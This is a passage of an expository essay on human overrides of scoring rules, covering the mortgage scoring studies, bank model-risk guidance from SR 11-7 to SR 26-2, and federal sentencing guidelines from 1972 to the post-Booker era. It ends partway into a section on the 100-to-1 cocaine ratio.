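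Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agreed that defaults jumped at a score of 620 but disputed the explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had advised lenders in the 1990s to look harder at applicants below 620, and a lender might follow that advice whether or not it meant to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman found loans for which defaults jumped at 620 but the share that lenders sold did not. Keys and colleagues replied that the share sold was too crude a measure, because loans above the cutoff could also sell faster.

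That dispute matters for deciding how much to blame the bond market. Both sides agree that lenders examined applicants below 620 more carefully, and this is more useful for the supervision of scores. Those applicants defaulted less often despite their lower scores, so the loan officers were catching something through their questions that the score missed. This is better evidence for human review than most banks' override records could provide, though it doesn't show how many good applicants were turned away because of the extra questions.

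*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) traces this loss of information over time. Investors saw a few figures about each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. As lenders sold more of their subprime loans between 1997 and 2006, they increasingly set interest rates by those figures and ignored whatever else they could have learned about the borrower.

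An invented example shows why this makes a model's predictions wrong. Among 100 applicants with a score of 640, 80 have steady prospects and a 5 percent chance of default. The other 20 expect to lose their jobs and have a 30 percent chance of default. In 1998 loan officers ask about work and refuse the 20, so 5 percent of the borrowers with that score default. An analyst fits a model to these loans, and it correctly predicts 5 percent. By 2006 the applicants and the meaning of every item in their files are the same, but loan officers no longer ask about work. All 100 applicants get loans, and 10 percent default instead of the predicted 5 percent.

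Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in real loans. A model they fitted to the earlier period predicted too few defaults in the later one, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information would have mattered most. House prices also stopped rising near the end of the later period, which would have raised defaults even with careful screening, so the change in lenders' behaviour may not explain the whole error. Whatever the cause, a supervisor who tested the model only on the older loans would have approved it.

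An institution that removes human review may justify the change with evidence that the score predicts well, when the score predicted well partly because people were still reviewing the cases.

### Lending to people the score would refuse

All of these studies count defaults, so they miss the people whom a scorecard wrongly refused, who had no loan to repay or default on. If a refused applicant borrows elsewhere, the first lender can buy the record of that loan from a credit bureau. But there is no such record for people whom every lender refuses, perhaps because all the lenders' scorecards share the same faulty factor.

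Compliance Action's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* (2005) describes large lenders that ran a test like the Asian lender's three weeks of approving everyone, but gave low credit limits to applicants they would normally have refused. Suppose a lender gives 500 such applicants a limit of $300 each. It expects 75 to default, but only 40 do. Chance might explain a difference of a dozen or so, so the original estimate was clearly too pessimistic. The lender has lost at most $12,000 (40 × $300), not counting staff time.

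The result applies most safely to small loans. Someone who can repay $300 may not be able to repay $5,000, and results from a few weeks of testing in a good year may not hold in a recession. Still, such a test costs little compared with refusing good customers for years.

### Scores outside lending

By the 2000s, insurers were using credit records to price car and home insurance. The FTC reported in 2007 that credit-based scores predicted car insurance claims, although it could not establish why. A regulator can at least repeat the comparison of scores with claims, because insurers keep claims records.

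Employers had weaker grounds for using credit records. They generally buy a version of the credit report rather than a score, and a manager then decides what to infer about a candidate from an unpaid bill. In 2010 an official of TransUnion, another national bureau, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. An employer that rejects someone for having debts will not find out how that person would have worked. Evidence that credit records predict repayment does not show that they predict job performance. The OCC had similarly warned banks not to apply a scorecard to a product for which nobody had tested it.

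Lenders could not fully check the effects of scores on their own applicants because, outside mortgages, federal law generally forbids them to record an applicant's race. When Congress asked in 2003 how scoring affected different groups, the Federal Reserve had to assemble the data itself. Its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) combined 301,536 anonymous credit records from TransUnion with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. The records covered the same people in June 2003 and December 2004, so the staff could see who had fallen behind on payments.

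In every group, people with higher scores defaulted less. But average scores differed widely between groups, and Black and Hispanic people scored lower than white and Asian people. To test whether some items in the scoring model predicted default only because they stood in for race, the staff rebuilt the model using people of a single race. Race did not vary in that model, so any such item should have lost most of its weight. The scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that the items were not just standing in for race.

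Age was different because the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for it. As a result, older people's scores were slightly too low and younger people's somewhat too high. Dropping credit history length would have made the model less accurate. The staff could correct its weight, but this lowered the scores of recent immigrants, whose short American credit histories resembled those of young people. Immigrants were already repaying better than their scores implied, so the correction made their scores less accurate, a trade-off nobody could have found by looking at one lender's applications.

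The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than others with the same score, and Asian borrowers less often. It lacked data on wealth, jobs and education that might have explained these differences. It also found that Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with the same score. Higher payments are harder to keep up, so some of the additional defaults could be a result of the higher interest rather than a reason for it.

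### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued fuller guidance on how banks should check their own models. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that capable people who did not build a model should criticise it and be able to get it changed.

According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new rules, the 2011 guidance made effective checking of models depend on "incentives, competence, and influence". An employee checking a mortgage model in 2005, for example, would have needed to understand why it mattered that loan officers had stopped asking about jobs. She would also have needed a salary that did not depend on how many loans the bank made, and enough standing that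 the head of lending could not ignore her. If she lacked any of these, the bank could have had a validation department and a file full of reports and still gone on using a bad model.

The guidance addressed much of what had gone wrong in earlier cases. It covered early warnings, checks of computer code, comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, and analysis of overrides. But it applied only to banks, so it did not apply to Equifax, which is a credit bureau.

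On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new text keeps effective challenge, and asks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It still mentions conflicting incentives, but only in a passage about roles and responsibilities. Other differences are larger:

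| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Over $1 billion in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Separation of validators from developers | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Override analysis and code checks | Discussed in detail | No detailed discussion |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific exclusion | Outside its scope |
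| Failure to follow the guidance | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The guidance states that it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Examiners can still act if poor handling of models breaks a law or makes a bank unsafe, but they would have to show the danger itself, whereas before they could point to a missing validation. A bank with an urgent business need may also use a model before validating it if it takes precautions such as limiting the model's use.

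The new definition of a model is also narrower, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit score still counts as a model, but a bank's rule to refuse everyone below 620 might not. The studies of the mortgage boom suggest such a cutoff can change how lenders behave as much as the score does.

In the same announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including the odds example, the standard way of counting overrides and the advice about outdated scorecards.

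The agencies cited experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as their reasons. They wanted each bank to fit its checks to its own risks. Examiners and banks had been treating the 2011 guidance as a checklist, which was a problem, especially for small banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that it did not require them to validate every model annually. A small bank that spends its budget on retesting a harmless spreadsheet has less left for checking the scorecard it uses to decide on loans.

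The agencies' guidance left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both were "novel and rapidly evolving". For these systems, the agencies told banks to rely on their general risk management. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance, saying it made room for responsible innovation.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agreed that the old framework fitted large language models badly, but objected that the regulators had removed it without replacing it. It pointed out that when several AI agents work on one process, each can pass its mistakes to the next. It also warned that a bank may have an AI committee and a list of approved tools and still be unable to name the person responsible for a particular system.

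*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (Reuters, June 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks where they used AI in lending, what human oversight they had and whether they could switch a system off. Those conversations are private, so applicants and researchers cannot learn from them what standard a bank has to meet. In April the agencies had promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but Reuters still described it as a plan in mid-June. Such a request would gather comments without imposing rules.

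The government was also reducing its checks for discrimination. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. That November the CFPB proposed to remove the doctrine from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it. In 2026 the bureau issued a final rule amending those provisions. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A credit card lender that wants to compare refusal rates by race still has to estimate each applicant's race, as life insurers would under Colorado's draft rule, and it now has much less reason to make the comparison.

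## Sentencing grids and the transfer of power from judges to prosecutors, 1972 to 2005

Before 1987, federal judges had no rule to override, so nobody could compare their decisions with one and count the differences, as a bank examiner could with a loan officer's decisions and the scorecard. Weinstein (1999) explains in *The Discontinuous Tradition of Sentencing Discretion* that a judge could choose any sentence between probation and the legal maximum without giving reasons, and that appeal courts almost never reviewed its length. For many prisoners, a parole board later decided how much of the sentence they served.

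Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, attacked this arrangement in lectures in 1972 and then in a book, *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Legislative History*, his criticisms helped shape the first major reform bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1975. Frankel wanted judges to sentence according to law, but he did not discuss whether written rules might shift their discretion to prosecutors, as Kate Stith, a law professor at Yale, points out in *The Arc of the Pendulum* (2008).

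Researchers soon measured how much judges disagreed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, a chapter of its 2004 review of the guidelines, describes the main studies. In 1974 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent identical reports on offenders to judges in and around New York and asked what sentence each would impose. The reports were based largely on 20 real cases. The judges' proposed sentences for the same offender often differed by several years, and in one case by more than 17.

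Most of these judges were about equally severe on average, but they disagreed about which crimes deserved long sentences. Suppose one judge gives drug dealers two years and fraudsters six, and another does the reverse. If each sentences as many dealers as fraudsters, both average four years. Comparing their averages would show no difference, even though every defendant's sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

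In 1981 Forst and Wellford put a different set of hypothetical cases to 264 federal judges. They attributed 21 percent of the variation in sentences to some judges being harsher overall, and another 34 percent to judges treating particular kinds of case differently. These figures probably exaggerate the differences between judges. When the economist Joel Waldfogel analysed real sentences imposed in one federal district before the guidelines, the corresponding figures were 2.3 and 9 percent.

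### A rule with a narrow exception

Minnesota adopted its grid in 1980. A judge there used the crime of conviction and the defendant's criminal record to find a sentence on the grid, and normally imposed it. The judge could impose a different sentence for "substantial and compelling" reasons, but had to state them, and either side could appeal.

Congress chose a tighter system in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished parole for future federal offenders and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines. Judges could depart from a range only for an aggravating or mitigating fact that the Commission had overlooked, or that was present to a degree it had not adequately considered. This is close to Meehl's broken-leg exception, since a judge needed a fact that the rule did not account for and could not depart simply because they disagreed with the rule.

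In 1978, senators had rejected an amendment that would have let judges depart from the guidelines because of an offender's characteristics even if the Commission had already considered them, and another that would have banned departures altogether. A Senate committee suggested that judges who disagreed with a guideline could tell the Commission.

The Commission described each guideline as covering a "heartland" of typical cases and left departures for unusual ones. It hoped to learn from the reasons judges gave for departing and revise the guidelines. But it also declared education, employment and family ties "not ordinarily relevant". A judge who wanted to give a single mother a shorter sentence therefore had to show that her family circumstances were exceptional, even if the judge thought ordinary ones should count.

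### One robbery in the grid

The federal grid has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for criminal record. Suppose that in about 2000 a man shows a gun to a bank clerk, takes $4,000 and pleads guilty. He once served six months in jail. The judge finds his range in four steps:

1. The base offence level for robbery is 20.
2. The judge adds 2 levels because he robbed a bank and 5 because he displayed a gun, which makes 27. Other adjustments, such as those for leading a group or obstructing the investigation, do not apply.
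3. The judge subtracts 3 levels because he promptly accepted responsibility, which leaves 24.
4. His earlier jail term earns 2 criminal history points, which put him in category II.

The table shows part of the grid, with prison terms in months.

| Offence level | Category I | Category II | Category VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30–37 | 33–41 | 63–78 |
| 22 | 41–51 | 46–57 | 84–105 |
| 24 | 51–63 | 57–71 | 100–125 |
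| 27 | 70–87 | 78–97 | 130–162 |

His range is 57 to 71 months, and the judge may choose any term within it without finding grounds for a departure. If the gun never comes up in court, the offence level falls to 19 and the range falls to 33 to 41 months. The prosecutor can also charge displaying the gun during the robbery as a separate crime, which adds at least seven years to the robbery sentence. The judge then leaves the gun out of the robbery calculation to avoid counting it twice.

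| How the case treats the gun | After a guilty plea | After a trial, with no credit for accepting responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions it | 33–41 months | 46–57 months |
| The judge adds 5 levels | 57–71 months | 78–97 months |
| The prosecutor charges it separately | 117–125 months | 130–141 months |

The judge's choice within the original range can change the sentence by 14 months, while the choices about the gun and the plea can change it by about eight years.

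The Commission foresaw part of this problem, and told judges to base sentences on what people had actually done, even if the prosecutor had not charged all of it. A judge who learned of the gun was supposed to count it. This made judges less dependent on the charges, but it also let them lengthen sentences on evidence too weak for a conviction. *Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Seghetti and Smith, 2007) gives the example of Ducan Fanfan, a drug offender whose range was five to six years on the jury's verdict alone. Facts found by the judge would have raised it to 15 to 16 years.

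### Koon and the rise in departures

A departure for "substantial assistance" is a sentence below the guideline range for a defendant who helps investigate or prosecute someone else. Only the prosecutor can ask for one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Downward Departures from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2003) counts these departures separately from other sentences below the range.

| Fiscal year | Within the range | Below it for substantial assistance | Below it for other reasons | Above it |
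|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 80.6% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 1995 | 71.0% | 19.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 2001 | 63.9% | 17.4% | 18.1% | 0.6% |

The Supreme Court decided *Koon v. United States* in 1996, between the dates in the table's second and third rows. Stacey Koon and Laurence Powell, two Los Angeles police officers, faced 70 to 87 months in prison for their part in the beating of the motorist Rodney King. The trial judge lowered the offense level from 27 to 19 and sentenced each of them to 30 months. The judge's reasons included King's misconduct, the risk that other prisoners would abuse the officers, and the loss of their careers.

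An appeal court reviewed the departure afresh and rejected it. The Supreme Court held that appeal courts should defer to a trial judge's decision to depart unless it was an abuse of discretion, partly because trial judges see many more guideline cases. It added that judges could consider any ground the Commission had not ruled out, if it made the case unusual enough. The Court accepted some of the trial judge's reasons but rejected the loss of the officers' careers as a ground, and sent the case back.

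Appeal courts interpreted this instruction in opposite ways, so a judge's freedom to override the grid now depended heavily on where the court sat. Weinstein found that from the decision until January 1998, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld every downward departure it reviewed, while seven other appeal courts reversed every one they reviewed.

Departures had been rising since 1991 and the mix of cases reaching the courts was changing, so *Koon* probably does not explain the whole increase from 8.4 to 18.1 percent. Immigration cases grew from 2,300 in 1991 to 10,457 in 2001, and prosecutors near the Mexican border coped by offering shorter sentences to defendants who quickly pleaded guilty and gave up certain rights. These arrangements, called fast-track programmes, often took the form of departures. In the border districts, the rate of departures for reasons other than substantial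 assistance reached 38.2 percent in 2001, compared with 10.4 percent elsewhere.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission estimated that the government initiated about 40 percent of the downward departures granted in 2001 for reasons other than substantial assistance. Judges gave the rest on their own initiative, in 10.9 percent of all cases. Adding the government's share to the departures for substantial assistance suggests that prosecutors sponsored below-range sentences in about 25 percent of all cases, more than twice the judges' rate.

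### The PROTECT Act

Members of Congress who wanted to restrain judges cited the increase from 5.8 to 18.1 percent. The Commission published its estimate of the government's share only in October 2003, six months after Congress acted on the larger figure. An override rate can be mistaken for a measure of disobedience because it does not show who asked for the overrides.

The PROTECT Act of April 2003 dealt mainly with crimes against children, but it also changed the rules on departures for nearly every federal crime. Appeal courts again had to decide for themselves whether a departure was justified, deferring to the trial judge only on its size. Judges had to put specific reasons for a departure in the written judgment. If an appeal court overturned a sentence, the judge could not depart again on a new ground. Chief judges had to make sure the Commission received the documents from each case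 within 30 days.

Congress also told the Commission to make downward departures substantially rarer, and stopped it from adding new grounds for them until May 2005. The 1984 Act had required at least three of the seven commissioners to be judges, but the new law allowed no more than three.

The Justice Department's supervision also became stricter. Attorney General John Ashcroft ordered prosecutors to report several kinds of departure to Washington within 14 days, including improper ones that had become common with a particular judge. Stith writes that the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee had already threatened to investigate the sentences of James Rosenbaum, a Minnesota judge who had testified that drug sentences under the guidelines were too severe. Judges have life tenure, so they had less to fear than loan officers whose employers counted overrides against them, but they now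 had reason to hesitate before making even a well-founded departure.

The Justice Department seldom appealed downward departures even before *Koon*, averaging only 38 appeals a year in the four years before the decision. In 2000 it appealed 13 out of nearly 10,000, not counting those for substantial assistance. The department blamed *Koon*'s lenient standard, but the few appeals before the decision and its usual success when it did appeal suggest otherwise. Prosecutors had also agreed to many of these departures, so they had no reason to appeal them.

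The rate of downward departures for reasons other than substantial assistance had already fallen to 16.8 percent in 2002, before the new law, and fell further to about 13 percent in 2003 and 2004.

### What prosecutors could decide

None of these controls on judges applied to a prosecutor's decision to leave a gun out of a case. The Commission had relied mainly on probation officers, who work for the courts, to tell judges what had happened. Each officer was supposed to investigate independently and calculate the defendant's range, but many depended on the prosecutor for information. Once the prosecution and defense had agreed on the facts, neither had a reason to volunteer more, and a judge who thought the guidelines too harsh had little reason to ask.

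Lawyers called this fact bargaining. They could also bargain over the charges, or over the date of the crime if an earlier edition of the guidelines was more lenient. In a 1996 survey that the U.S. Sentencing Commission cites, probation offices in 43 percent of responding districts said the guideline calculations in plea agreements reflected the full facts half the time or less. Schulhofer and Nagel, who studied ten districts in the early years of the guidelines, estimated that lawyers got around the guidelines in 20 to 35 percent of cases. These figures are rough because a successful fact bargain keeps a fact out of the record.

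For more direct evidence, the Commission compared the conduct that probation officers described with the penalties defendants received in a sample of cases from 2000. Among people who had used a gun in drug or violent crimes, about 20 percent received the separate statutory penalty, 35 percent had levels added under the guidelines, and 49 percent received neither. (A few received both, and the margin of error was about ten percentage points.) In the invented bank robbery, these outcomes would mean sentences of roughly ten, five and three years respectively.

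Some of these decisions may have reflected weak evidence about the gun. Weak evidence is a less likely explanation for how rarely prosecutors used the law that doubled the minimum sentence for drug traffickers with an earlier drug felony, because criminal records are easy to prove. Prosecutors had to file a notice to trigger the longer sentence, so they could threaten a defendant with it and then not file. In the 1995 and 2000 samples, fewer than 7 percent of eligible defendants received the longer sentence.

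The harsher penalties may also have fallen more heavily on Black defendants. In 1995, Black defendants made up 48 percent of those who seemed to qualify for the separate gun charge, 56 percent of those whom prosecutors charged with it, and 64 percent of those convicted of it. An analysis of earlier data on mandatory penalties found that the racial gap disappeared after allowing for other factors, including whether the defendant had pleaded guilty. But prosecutors could use the threat of the charge to obtain the plea, so allowing for pleas could hide unequal treatment.

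Departures for substantial assistance gave prosecutors still more influence. If the prosecutor asked for one, the judge almost always granted it and decided how large it should be. If the prosecutor did not ask, the judge could not reward the defendant's help this way. Most judges in one survey said they had seen defendants give substantial help without the prosecutor requesting a departure. In 2001 these departures cut sentences by an average of 43 months, compared with 20 months for other downward departures. In 2002, prosecutors obtained them for more than 40 percent of defendants in three districts and for fewer than 5 percent in three others.

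Some of that variation reflected different local methods of reaching similar results. Prosecutors in a district that rarely rewarded cooperation might reduce charges instead. But not all differences cancelled out. John Gleeson, a judge and former prosecutor, calculated that a drug courier who landed in a district where prosecutors did not offer a particular reduction could face a penalty more than 50 percent higher than a similar courier who landed in a district where they did.

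The Justice Department issued national rules to limit such differences. From 1989, it told prosecutors to charge the most serious offence they could readily prove and to agree only to accurate facts. Ashcroft repeated the rule in 2003 with a list of exceptions. Stith argues that officials in Washington could not enforce the rule because they had no way to review every charge and plea agreement. Judges had to explain each departure to an appeal court, but a prosecutor who dropped a charge usually answered only to the local office.

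By 1996, about three-quarters of federal trial judges said that prosecutors had more influence than judges over the final sentence. The share of federal convictions that came from trials also fell, from about 13 percent in 1987 to just over 8 percent in 1996 and 2.9 percent in 2002. Both the guidelines and the long mandatory minimum sentences that Congress passed for drug crimes in 1986 contributed to these changes. With the guidelines, both sides could estimate in advance roughly how much each charge and each fact would affect the sentence, so a prosecutor could make a precise and credible plea offer.

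### Stith and Cabranes's objection

Stith and José Cabranes, a federal appeal judge, criticised the system in *Fear of Judging* (1998). They called facts such as displaying a gun "Guidelines crimes", because a defendant could spend years in prison for them without a charge, a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Stith wrote in her later article that the guidelines gave prosecutors "indecent power relative to both defendants and judges". Prosecutors had always chosen the charges, but before 1987 a judge who thought a charge too harsh could usually impose a short sentence, and a defendant could hope for one.

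The guidelines' severity strengthened the threat. Stith reports that the average prison sentence rose from 28 months in 1986 to 50 months in the period 1989 to 1996. The share of offenders who got probation fell from about half to less than 15 percent. A grid with much shorter sentences would have restricted judges just as tightly but given prosecutors less to bargain with.

She also doubts that anyone can measure how well judges complied with the guidelines. Nobody can say that a plea agreement left out the "actual" facts without knowing what they were, and the two sides never tested them in court. This objection is strongest where the evidence was uncertain, and weaker for the drug traffickers with earlier convictions, whose records were not in serious dispute.

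### Did judges become more alike?

Defenders of the guidelines can point to good evidence that differences between judges shrank. Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over time each judge should receive a similar mix. If one judge's average sentence is much longer than a colleague's, the judge is the likely reason. Researchers compared the gaps between judges' averages before and after 1987.

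In 1999, Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges' sentences in 26 cities before and after the guidelines. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, to 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The percentage fell by about a third, but the number of months, which is what would matter to a defendant, fell by only a fifth because sentences had become longer.

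Commission staff also found a decline. Among judges in nine cities who had served both before and after the change, the share of variation in sentences due to a judge's overall severity fell from 2.32 to 1.24 percent. In a larger group of 41 cities, it fell from 2.40 to 1.64 percent. But judges' influence grew in robbery and immigration cases, and in drug cases the share of variation due to the city where the court sat rose from 6.2 to 12.7 percent. The staff could not tell how much of this came from different crimes in different cities.

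The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that the guidelines had made "significant progress" in reducing disparity between judges. But Stith, a co-author of the 26-city study, considers the one-month drop it found small and thinks mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes may explain it. She also cites a study by Lacasse and Payne, which found that the identity of the judge mattered more after the guidelines than before. The Commission replies that further tests in the 26-city study pointed to the guidelines rather than to changes in judges or cases. Together, the studies suggest that differences between judges' average sentences fell modestly, with some doubt about how much of the drop the guidelines caused.

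Randomly assigning cases to judges cannot reveal disparity between prosecutors, because it spreads the prosecutors' decisions evenly among the judges. Suppose two judges each sentence 100 identical bank robbers who plead guilty. In each group, prosecutors mention the gun in 50 cases and leave it out in the other 50. Both judges choose the bottom of every range, which is 57 months when the gun is mentioned and 33 months when it is not. Each judge therefore averages 45 months, and comparing them shows no disparity, even though half the robbers serve 24 months longer than the other half for the same crime.

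### Reasons on the record

The defenders' other main argument is that the guidelines made sentencing more open. Before 1987, researchers could usually explain only 30 to 40 percent of the variation in federal sentences. By the early 2000s they could explain more than 80 percent, because the guidelines named the relevant facts and the Commission collected data on each case. Before the guidelines, a judge could impose a ten-year sentence without explaining it. Under them, a defendant could see how the judge had reached a range, and could appeal if the judge had added levels wrongly. Judges who departed from the range had to give reasons that an appeal court, the Commission and the public could examine.

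But the 80 percent figure depends on the facts that reached the judge. If the lawyers agree to leave out a gun and the judge imposes 35 months, the guidelines appear to explain that sentence perfectly. When two robbers receive different sentences because only one of them got such a fact bargain, the gap looks like a difference between their crimes.

Gleeson thought the guidelines had still achieved their essential goal of controlling judges' discretion. He thought differences between prosecutors were inevitable because regions have different crimes and attitudes, and that the Commission should not try to remove them. Many judges also came to think better of the guidelines. In 1991, 36 percent of judges told the Commission that the guidelines reduced disparity. In a differently worded survey ten years later, 69 percent said the guidelines often or almost always avoided disparity. Secret bargaining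 also existed before the guidelines. Weinstein, who had practised criminal law in New York and Washington, recalls that even without guidelines prosecutors commonly agreed not to tell the judge certain things.

Some bargains probably led to fairer sentences than the grid would have. Schulhofer and Nagel saw many of them as hidden departures, which lawyers used when the guidelines gave too much weight to drug quantities and too little to the defendant. An open departure for the same reason would have shown the Commission that a guideline needed changing, just as repeated overrides can reveal a gap in a scorecard. When lawyers bargained over the facts instead, the guideline appeared to the Commission to have worked normally.

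The U.S. Sentencing Commission warned in 2004 that restricting open departures might produce more hidden ones. The lower departure rate after the PROTECT Act could therefore mean that judges were following the guidelines more closely, or that lawyers were settling more sentences before the judge saw the case. The Commission said the new policies were too recent to evaluate. Two months later, in January 2005, the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*.

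## What happened when judges regained the power to leave the grid, 2005 to 2026

A Wisconsin jury convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to sell, after hearing evidence of 92.5 grams. The grid's range for those facts was 210 to 262 months, about 17 to 22 years. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the range to between 30 years and life, and the judge gave him 30 years. In *United States v. Booker*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the sentence violated his right to a jury trial, because the grid was binding and the additional years depended on facts that no jury had found.

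A different group of five justices chose the remedy. They made the guidelines advisory instead of requiring juries to decide every fact that raised a range. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) explain in *Booker Rules* that the Court struck out two provisions of the 1984 Act, one that limited the grounds for departures and one that required appeal courts to enforce those limits. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could then leave it by a departure, on the guidelines' own grounds, or by a variance, on the wider grounds in the sentencing statute, which include the defendant's history and character. Appeal courts would decide only whether the sentence was reasonable.

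Institutions rarely restore a power like this after 18 years, so the change works as a rough natural experiment. It is rough because the PROTECT Act had pushed the departure rate unusually low just before the decision, and the mix of federal crimes changed greatly afterwards.

### Protection for judges who left the range

For months, judges disagreed about what "advisory" meant. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker* (2006), some counted only facts proved beyond reasonable doubt, others carried on as before, and some ignored the range. By early 2006 the appeal courts agreed that every judge had to start by calculating the range, and six of them presumed that any sentence inside it was reasonable, a presumption the Supreme Court approved in 2007. Judges therefore ran less risk of reversal if they followed the grid than if they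 left it.

*Gall v. United States*, in December 2007, reduced that risk. Brian Gall had helped sell ecstasy for about seven months as a student in Iowa, then quit, finished his degree and became a builder. Prosecutors charged him more than three years after he quit. His range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation. An appeal court overturned the sentence, saying that such a large variance required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court restored the probation. It told appeal courts to defer to trial judges on sentences both inside and outside the range, and not to measure variances by a percentage formula. Judges still had to give stronger reasons for larger variances.

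### How often judges left the range

The first row of this table combines the 2001 departure figures with the U.S. Sentencing Commission's estimate of how many the government had initiated. The other rows come from the Commission's 2006 report, its annual table *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, and the preliminary figures in its *Quarterly Data Report* (2026). Fiscal years begin in October.

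| Period | Within the range | Below it with the government's support | Below it on the judge's own decision | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | 63.9% | 24.6% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Year after *Booker* | 62.2% | 23.7% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 51.5% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 59.1% | 18.6% | 17.9% | 4.4% |

Sentencing in the year after *Booker* looks little different from 2001. But judges' own below-range sentences had more than doubled from about 5.5 percent in the year that began in mid-2003, when the PROTECT Act was new. Whether the decision looks like a revolution or a non-event therefore depends on the baseline. The larger change came later, and by fiscal 2022 only 41.9 percent of sentences were within the range.

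The share of sentences within the range then rose again, mostly because immigration cases made up more of the total rather than because judges had returned to the grid. In fiscal 2025, judges sentenced 70 percent of immigration defendants within the range, compared with 40 percent of other defendants. The Defender Services Office, which supports federal public defenders, noted that immigration cases had grown from 30 percent of the total in fiscal 2024 to 35.7 percent in the first nine months of fiscal 2025. They reached 40.9 percent in the six months to March 2026.

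The last row also reflects a change in counting. Fast-track pleas used to produce a departure below the range, but since November 2025 they lower the range itself. About 5 percent of all defendants now count as within the range for that reason. Outside immigration, the within-range share was still only about 43 percent, and judges went below the range on their own initiative in 26 percent of cases.

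Prosecutors still supported more below-range sentences than judges imposed without their support. Judges also used their freedom to be harsher. Above-range sentences rose from 0.6 percent of all sentences in 2001 to 4.8 percent in 2025, and in the latest six months more than two-fifths of them came from a single district, Western Texas.

How often judges sentence within the range varies widely by district. In fiscal 2025, they did so in 76.4 percent of cases in Western Texas and 11.8 percent in Northern California. Immigration cases explain part of that gap. They are less likely to explain the gap in New York, between 58.9 percent in the northern district and 24.9 percent in the southern. The same appeals court reviews cases from both New York districts.

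### How strongly the range still pulled

Judges who left the range often stayed fairly close to it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that in the year after *Booker*, about two-thirds of the reductions judges made on their own were less than 40 percent below the bottom of the range. About 60 percent of sentences within the range were at the very bottom, the same as before. Sentences did not become shorter overall, although *Booker*'s critics had predicted the collapse of sentencing reform. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* (2025), an essay on the decision's first twenty years, puts the average sentence at 47.9 months in fiscal 2003 and 52 months in 2023, though the mix of crimes had changed.

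These figures are consistent with anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later judgments towards it, but they do not prove it. The grid sets higher ranges for armed robbers than for shoplifters, but a judge who had never seen it would also punish armed robbers more. A proper test would pair the same crime with different numbers. In an experiment that Birte Englich and two colleagues published in 2006, German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and rolled dice that the researchers had secretly loaded. Those who rolled a total of nine proposed an average sentence of about eight months, while those who rolled three proposed about five. The sentences were hypothetical, and judges might resist a random number better in real cases, but federal judges are legally required to start from the grid's range.

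Marvin Peugh's case is closer to a real test. He committed bank fraud around 2000, when the guideline range for his conduct was 30 to 37 months. By the time he was sentenced, the Commission had raised the range to 70 to 87 months, and the judge chose 70. The government argued that the higher range could not have harmed him because it was only advice. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2013. It called the guidelines the "lodestone" of sentencing and held that a court could not apply a harsher edition issued after the crime.

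The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026) describes the guidelines as the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence. Their pull on judges is therefore partly intended, but it does harm when the range is wrong.

### The 100-to-1 cocaine ratio

The best-known wrong range came from a 1986 law. Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine, and a ten-year minimum for 50 grams of crack or 5,000 grams of powder. The Commission then built the same 100-to-1 ratio into the grid for larger and smaller amounts.

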